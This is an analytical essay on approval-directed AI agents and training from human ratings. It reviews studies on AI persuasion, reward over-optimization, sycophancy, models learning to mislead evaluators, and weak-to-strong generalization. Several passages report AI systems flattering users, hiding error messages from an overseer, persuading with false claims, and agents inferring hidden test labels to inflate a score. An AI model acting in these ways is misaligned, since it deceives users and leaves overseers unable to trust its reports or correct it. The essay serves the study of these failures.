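One way to avoid relying on raters' opinions is to measure how the AI's work affects people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

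The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

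The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number closely correlated with persuasiveness for both humans and AI. The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more, which makes its advantage largely one of scale, in the sense used earlier, although matching elite debaters at their own pace is also impressive.

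The AI's advantage extended to donations. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for it for years. The AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence per person, and the canvassers by 7 pence. The effects on attitudes had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

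These experiments support the claim that AI can outperform some of the best experts at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. But false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. So Hugh's approval after a long conversation with such a system would be weak evidence that the system was right.

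### Correct by an independent standard

A blind comparison can show discovery, since raters can recognize work that is better than what a person produced. Showing correction, where the AI is right and the raters are wrong, requires a standard independent of the raters, because they decide who wins the comparison.

Some recent results meet such a standard. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT‑5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be to guarantee some kind of order in it. Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, later verified the proof. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that this more recent model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

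Models score lower on professional work when every detail has to be right. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested Astra on questions about professional documents, and it met every criterion on 31% of attempts. Human professionals might also miss a criterion in most attempts, so this doesn't show that they do better than Astra. But a model can win most comparisons against professionals and still make mistakes in most of its work.

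The robotics tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also had an independent standard, the hidden score, and the improvement there came from ratings. It is much harder to attribute current models' gains to ratings, since leading developers now also rely heavily on outcome-based training. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to a combination of pre-training (learning from large amounts of existing data), reinforcement learning and alignment work, without saying how much each contributed. The reinforcement learning could have used human ratings, checkable results, or both. To measure how much each kind of reward contributes, developers would have to train and compare models that differ only in the reward they receive.

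GDPval doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because it compares finished AI products with people. Some of the improvement it measures doesn't come from training. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT‑5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work carefully, and they also had GPT‑5 pick the best of four attempts, a small version of the search described in the previous section. The summarization experiment isolates the effect of ratings much better, and it shows that they can make a model outperform ordinary writers.

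## Does the agent inherit and enlarge the overseer's mistakes?

Ratings can improve a model even when raters often err, as long as their errors are random and cancel out over many comparisons. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose Hugh consistently mistakes length for quality. An approval-directed agent that predicts him accurately will inherit this mistake and write long reports, and the mistake will harm its reports about as much as it harms Hugh's own.

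Search can also enlarge a mistake. There may be a rare kind of report that Hugh would consider superb but that is in fact disastrous. Hugh would probably never write one by accident, so his misjudgment ordinarily does no harm. An agent that considers 10,000 drafts and hands in the one Hugh would like best has a good chance of finding one.

### Why a wider search helps and then harms

Take the drafts from the section on search, whose true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, and let Hugh's rating errors also have variance 1. In that setting a wider search always helped. Now suppose that one draft in 10,000 is a trap. Hugh would rate it above all the others, and its true quality is −5. If the n drafts include no trap, the top-rated one has an expected quality of m(n)/√2, as before. If they include one, Arthur hands in the trap. With p = 1/10,000, the expected quality is

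$$(1-p)^n \cdot \frac{m(n)}{\sqrt{2}} \; - \; 5\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

| Drafts | Chance of at least one trap | Expected quality without traps | Expected quality with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 300 | 3% | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | −2.16 |

Expected quality peaks at about 300 drafts. At that point, one more draft adds about 0.0007 through ordinary selection, because few new drafts beat the best of 300 and those that do beat it narrowly. But the extra draft also has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a trap, which would replace a draft of quality 2 with one of quality −5, so this risk lowers expected quality by about 0.0007 as well. As the search widens, the loss from each further draft stays roughly the same while the gain shrinks, to about 0.0002 at 1,000 drafts.

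With 10,000 drafts, Arthur does much worse than if it had handed in its first attempt, which would have averaged about 0. Hugh can't tell this from his ratings, because the drafts he receives look better to him the longer Arthur searches. The damage depends on both how bad the traps are and how common they are. If they were mediocre, with a quality of 0, the top-rated of 10,000 drafts would still average 1.0.

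### Over-optimization in experiments

The traps in the table are assumptions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether real reward models have something like them. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers for a high proxy score, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

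The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, α measures how much optimization helps at the start, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results at 60,000.

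Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimize the same proxy more than a smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring about more capable agents, but the researchers tried only two sizes and think future models may become able to game a proxy deliberately.

Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the downturn by themselves, since with such errors a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected gold score. This agrees with the earlier calculation about search. They attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

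The gold model corresponds to Hugh, and the proxy corresponds to Arthur's prediction of him. The experiment therefore measures the effect of Arthur mispredicting Hugh, an error that more ratings can fix. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out the other source of over-optimization, a gap between what raters choose and what they want. An Arthur that predicted Hugh perfectly would still choose the trap in the table.

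For misprediction, later work gives an idea of how many ratings a given amount of search requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain grew in line with √(log M). Their theory sets a limit on the gain of any method that learns from such comparisons:

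$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization can help while K is the smaller term. Once the data term is smaller, the comparisons can't improve the answers further, and more optimization only adds risk. Best-of-n has a K of about log n − 1, so the number of drafts an agent can safely consider grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gains grow slowly, though, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

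The result held when Aouad and colleagues randomly flipped a third of the labels. It doesn't cover raters who share a bias, and the researchers haven't yet tested the formula with human ratings.

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much it helps to collect fresh ratings as the model changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd·log k.

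### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a clear example of an error that models can pick up from raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. They tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also often went along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they named the right one when asked directly.

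To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT‑4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and then predicted people's choices from those features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. Being more truthful also made a response more likely to be chosen.

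"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 common misconceptions to compare persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

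The evidence that optimization increases sycophancy is mixed. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings aren't its only source. Models also don't always copy the errors in their labels.

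A poor judge can also pass over good answers that the search has found. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and had different judges each pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always favored the truth still picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because the model had produced nothing better. The Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time.

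Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy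 and trusted the users over the testers.

GPT‑4o had several overseers who disagreed. Users approved of individual answers on the spot, while the experts, and later OpenAI, disapproved of the overall pattern. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's proposal, thinks for a few hours about each action, so he would have a better chance of noticing flattery than a user clicking thumbs-up. The case shows that rated approval can mislead a developer. It doesn't show how much of the shift the ratings caused, because OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

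Newer work suggests that people's preferences encourage sycophancy less uniformly than the earlier findings implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs of responses tied, and the largest gaps often appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data contains local pressure to agree, which varies with the subject, the validity of the claim and how the ratings are collected. If so, an approval-directed agent could inherit a tendency to flatter in some areas but not others, and a developer who checked only the average might miss it.

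### Approval without correctness

If training on ratings enlarges the raters' mistakes, people should approve of the model's work more often without the work getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

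For the question task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model and another with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved.

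| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

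Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the original study's code. In the question task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. In about 86–88% of cases, the code also cut the story too short for the answering model to work out the answer, so the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

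Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result for the general reward. Then they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the setup.

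They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming models, though they found that the code had cut off around 30% of the programming problems too. They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training has this effect. It is better evidence of what happens when the rater can't check the work, and the human results are still worrying there because evaluators accepted as many as seven in ten wrong answers.

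### What the overseer cannot see

The reward model that never saw the story had a blind spot in the strict sense, because it lacked information that no amount of careful reasoning could have supplied. People can be in the same position. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People judging it from video could not correct this, because a near miss looked like a grasp.

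*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this problem, known as partial observability, mathematically. It considers people who rate an agent's behavior from incomplete observations, based on what they believe happened. Suppose training produces the policy these raters would score highest, and that policy isn't actually the best one. The paper proves that, if the observations follow deterministically from what happens, the agent must make its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), make its good work more visible in a way that makes the actual results worse (overjustification), or both.

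Suppose Arthur installs software and Hugh sees only the log. Installation works 80% of the time and is worth 1 when it does. If the log shows any errors that occur, Hugh's ratings average 0.8. If Arthur turns off the error messages, Hugh always sees a clean log, thinks there is a 90% chance that everything worked, and rates the work 0.9. Training on his ratings therefore favors hiding the errors, which is called deceptive inflation, even though installation works no more often and Hugh can no longer fix the failures.

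Now suppose the installation always works. Hugh would still rate a clean log 0.9, because he has some doubt. If Arthur spends an extra hour producing a detailed record that removes Hugh's doubt, Hugh rates the work at 1, minus 0.05 for the delay. This overjustification raises the rating from 0.9 to 0.95 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.95.

In both cases Arthur can predict Hugh's rating perfectly, and Hugh can reason flawlessly from what he sees. If developers know what Hugh can and can't observe, they can sometimes infer his values from his ratings, but at other times several sets of values fit the ratings equally well.

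Christiano's definition avoids part of the problem, since Arthur should predict the rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation. If Hugh did understand it, he would know about the missing error messages and give a lower rating. But the ratings available for training come from Hugh after he has seen only the log.

### Does the design fail gracefully?

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to "fail gracefully" when its developers make a small mistake in specifying it. In his example on Arbital, the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates proposed actions superficially. The agent, Arthur, does careless work as a result, and Hugh soon notices, unless he deliberately approved of hiding the problem. In contrast, an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to conceal the mistake, because its user would correct the mistake if they noticed it.

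Christiano also expects an agent that simply misunderstands Hugh to tend to do nothing rather than something malicious. Hugh can guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh". In high-stakes situations, Christiano would have Arthur consult Hugh occasionally even when it correctly predicts his answer, so that it also asks when its prediction is wrong.

The GPT‑4o episode fits this argument reasonably well, although GPT‑4o wasn't an approval-directed agent in Christiano's sense. The fault was unpleasant, people noticed it within days, and OpenAI restored the old version. But the flattery was visible, and people are much less likely to notice a silent log, or a flaw in a program that passes all the tests they think of.

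The trap in the first table is also a different kind of failure from careless work. Arthur works hard and Hugh gives the highest possible rating, but the result is far worse than a random draft. Consulting the real Hugh doesn't help, because he likes the trap too. The graceful failure argument is good when errors are small and spread evenly over Hugh's ratings, but weak when they are rare and large and the search is wide. Aouad and colleagues cite a model by Henrik Marklund and colleagues that takes the second case further. In it, an agent that optimizes an objective over a large enough range of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

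Christiano also replies, as discussed in the section on search, that an agent whose internal steps also follow Hugh's approval has no reason to look for actions he overrates. This deals with an agent that deliberately exploits him, including one that would manipulate him. But a search can find rating errors without looking for them. For example, "Write 10,000 drafts and hand in the one I would like best" sounds harmless, and Hugh might well approve of every step, yet the chosen draft could be one he overrates.

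Hugh could avoid the trap by approving a more cautious procedure. If Arthur wrote 10,000 drafts and picked one at random from the best-rated 100, the expected quality would be about 1.8 instead of −2.2, because only about one in 100 of those drafts is a trap. Alignment researchers call this rule a quantilizer. When there are no traps, it does worse than picking the top-rated draft, which would average 2.7, so Hugh would choose it only if he suspected that his judgment had such flaws.

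Hugh can also misjudge the internal steps. If Arthur considers many possible steps and takes the one Hugh would rate highest, he will still tend to pick steps Hugh overrates, though on a smaller scale. Small steps are usually easier to judge, and Hugh may be less likely to make enormous errors about them, so basing the internal steps on his approval could still reduce the problem considerably.

It also requires an agent whose internal decisions follow Hugh's approval. Christiano thinks the most important question to follow up is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it. Developers who search for a system by testing its behavior from outside have little control over how it works internally. They could find an agent that maximizes Hugh's reported approval in every test but not elsewhere, just as evolution selected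 people for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it. Christiano later became more hopeful that this kind of search could produce approval-directed agents. Preference training rewards a language model's outputs, so a high score by itself doesn't show that Hugh would have approved of the computation that produced them.

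## Can a model learn what its overseer meant when the overseer's labels are wrong?

Suppose Hugh marks 1,000 chess moves as good or bad and gets 250 of them wrong. An agent trained on his marks could learn to reproduce them, mistakes included, or it could learn which moves are good, as Hugh intended. Researchers call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does the task better than the supervisor. If this happens reliably, an agent can correctly judge cases that its overseer gets wrong.

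### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tested this with models in both roles, since nobody yet had a much smarter model for people to supervise. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a competent but flawed supervisor. The small model then labeled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

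$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with true labels. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of pictures. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A smaller student had a higher PGR, 58%, but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because it reached just 63.7% even with true labels.

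The main experiments used language models from the GPT‑4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even across the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
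| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training on the conversations without their ratings |

The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

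The last task in the table, reward modeling, is the closest to what Arthur does, and plain training recovered the least there. The "truth" in that task was people's recorded preferences, so a perfect score would have meant that the student reproduced human ratings after learning from a weaker model's guesses at them. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show the student exceeding the humans' judgment.

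### Why the student can do better

The student has learned a great deal before it sees any labels. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the things the student has learned is wanted, rather than teach it the skill, and it can do that with labels that are often wrong.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that training a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels can make the right answers easier to find inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the strong model's internal activations, using correct answers, and it got 72% of a set of language questions right. When they first trained the strong model on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier got 78% right. That was close to the 82% the model got when they trained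 all of it on correct answers.

Random mistakes are also hard to learn. Suppose Hugh's 250 wrong marks fall on moves at random. An agent that marks new moves correctly will agree with Hugh 75% of the time, and no other rule can do better, because nothing about a move indicates whether Hugh will mark it wrong. Training Arthur to match Hugh's marks therefore pushes it toward marking moves correctly. Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as a weak model's. Student models trained on the flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels.

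Now suppose that Hugh's 250 mistakes are all knight sacrifices, which he always marks as bad. An agent that judges every move correctly still agrees with him 75% of the time. An agent that judges moves correctly except for marking knight sacrifices as bad agrees with him 100% of the time, so training favors it. Hugh is as accurate as before, but the agent now learns to copy his mistakes.

In a version of this case, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the features the student used, so that the student could easily reproduce its answers. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. In an extreme version, they added a line to every question stating the supervisor's guess. Average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to about 5% with it.

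In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Little in their students' training would have taught them what mistakes a small language model makes, whereas a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model would most easily learn the mistakes that its overseer shares with other people.

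### Answering honestly or answering like a person

Christiano described the same danger for an AI that answers questions. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training one only on questions that people can answer reliably. He hopes it will learn the "intended policy", which answers honestly from everything the AI knows. But it could learn the "instrumental policy", which does whatever scores well in training, for example by predicting what a person would say. Both policies score well on the training questions, but their answers differ on questions that people couldn't have answered.

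The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two cases in which a human sees the same picture of a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond is still there in the first case and gone in the second. When asked whether the diamond is there, an AI that simulates the human says "yes" both times, while an AI that translates its own knowledge into words says "no" in the second case.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect the instrumental policy. If the training answers contain predictable errors, that policy fits the answers better than honesty does. And an AI that already has to predict people for another task can reuse that ability, while it may have to develop a new one to put its own knowledge into words.

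Using only reliable labels removes the first reason but leaves the second, and it relies on training on easy cases carrying over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles too. Training on easy puzzles with correct solutions improved the models on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than with no such training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, training on easy examples often worked well for large models.

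### Accuracy is the wrong thing to measure

Later theory makes the role of the supervisor's errors more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that learns by a fixed linear rule and can represent only some patterns. For one supervisor, the simplest case of their result is

$$\text{gain} = \lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 - \lVert f_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$$

The gain is the supervisor's average squared error minus the student's. Here e_out is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and f_out is the part of the truth that it can't represent. The student filters out e_out and inherits the rest of the supervisor's error. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in each of two situations. The student's is 3 when most of the supervisor's error is of a kind the student can't represent, and 6 when most of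 it is of a kind the student can.

Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabeled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce or increase error. They construct two cases that look identical without true answers. Training on the same supervisor's labels reduces error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other, so developers need some correct labels to tell the cases apart.

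Most other theories also depend on some mismatch between student and supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than its teacher, it trains under a stronger penalty for fitting the labels closely, or it stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether the student needs any such advantage. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models and found larger gains on tasks where the student and supervisor were less alike. If the same holds for human overseers, an Arthur that thinks very much like Hugh would improve less on Hugh's judgment.

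Students commonly outperform their supervisors, but a developer can't assume they will in a new setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that when new cases differed from the training cases, plain training often left the student worse than its supervisors. The paper's method, which learns how much to trust each of several weak supervisors, beat alternatives by over 30% on such cases. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that on two sets of math problems, students trained on answers alone did worse than their teachers, and it recommends training on step-by-step reasoning. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy limit the student's success, and training for too long makes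 the student copy the supervisor's errors.

### Learning without the overseer's labels

If the student already knows the answers, the developers might do better to drop the labels. Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 study of models that mislead evaluators, tried this with another group. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model itself, by trying to maximize

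$$U = \alpha P - I$$

P measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, I counts contradictions (such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled correct), and α sets the balance between them. The search starts from a few random labels and proposes one label at a time. It accepts changes that raise U and occasionally others, to avoid getting stuck. The developers then train the model on the labels it found.

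On judging solutions to school math problems, a model trained this way was 77.0% accurate, and one trained on correct labels was 78.1% accurate. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless answer, ICM scored 68.0%, and training on human labels scored 65.5%. The answer counted as correct in that last test was the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted the group's judgment better than training on individuals' labels did, but this doesn't show that the group was wrong.

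In another task, the model read two blog posts and judged which one a man had written. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender, so they didn't depend on annotators' judgment. Wen and colleagues chose this task only because models are far better at it than people. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. Here the model did exceed the people whose labels would otherwise have trained it, although the humans judged only 100 test examples.

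The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. Another Anthropic reward model produced those scores, so they don't show that either assistant was better than human judgment.

ICM can find only concepts that stand out to the model. To show this, the researchers made up an overseer who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference from the request to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. Even bad labels from the overseer would have hinted at the rule.

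Models may also learn a concept that is more salient than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods related to ICM that take less compute, along with methods that train on easy tasks. When they asked models to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, most methods learned to detect the statements' political leaning instead. They also tried training sets with very few wrong or malicious examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), attributes the varying success of such methods to whether what the model learned in pre-training is a good approximation of how the data arises.

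### AI agents work on the problem

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Two human researchers had first spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding without changes to its basic design.

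Some methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) try to separate what the teacher meant from the labels it gave. One, which achieved a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the strong model's opinion. Suppose the strong model thinks there is a 90% chance that answer A is better, and the teacher picks B on a kind of question that it gets right 70% of the time. The probability that A is better is then 0.9 × 0.3/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%, so the student learns A despite the teacher's label.

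When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect the strong model's own opinions, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels.

The high scores also depended on feedback from correct labels, which an overseer of superhuman work would lack. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the PGR, which the scoring system computed from those labels. They used this in unplanned ways. One ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each math problem. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but the PGR of 0.97 still measures how well agents can do this research when someone already has the true answers. Anthropic's *Automated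 researchers mitigate alignment failures* has since extended the approach to public benchmarks of failures such as sycophancy.

### Following ratings or following what they stand for

An Arthur that predicts Hugh's ratings perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, so it gains nothing from weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate them perfectly given unlimited data. Collecting more ratings helps when Arthur mispredicts Hugh, but it also makes Arthur better at reproducing Hugh's mistakes.

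If Arthur has seen only a few hundred ratings, it may infer from them that Hugh wants good moves and play a winning sacrifice. This corrects Hugh's mistake, but Hugh would still mark the sacrifice down if he considered it. On a strict reading, Arthur is no longer approval-directed, because it didn't take the action Hugh would rate highest. It is pursuing its own idea of a good move, with Hugh's ratings as evidence. This gives up part of the safety Christiano wanted from the design, since Arthur takes actions whose benefit Hugh can't see. Arthur may also be wrong about what Hugh meant, as with the overseer who likes poems about the sun.

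On another reading, Arthur is doing what the design asks, which is to follow Hugh's considered ratings rather than the quick ones used in training. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano similarly hopes to train an AI to give the answers of an idealized human, without a real person's errors. If Hugh marks a sacrifice as bad after ten seconds but would approve of it after three hours, an Arthur that plays it has exceeded Hugh's quick ratings by following his considered judgment more closely, but that judgment is still the ceiling.

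This reading becomes less useful the more Hugh has to be idealized. Burns and colleagues assume in their alignment plan that a model can extend a concept like honesty as people would endorse "if we could understand everything the superhuman model understands". A Hugh who understood that much would approve of almost any action that is really good, so the ceiling would rule out very little. It would also offer little protection, because nobody can find out what he would say. Christiano's milder version, in which Hugh has a few hours at his desk to think, keeps both the ceiling and the protection.

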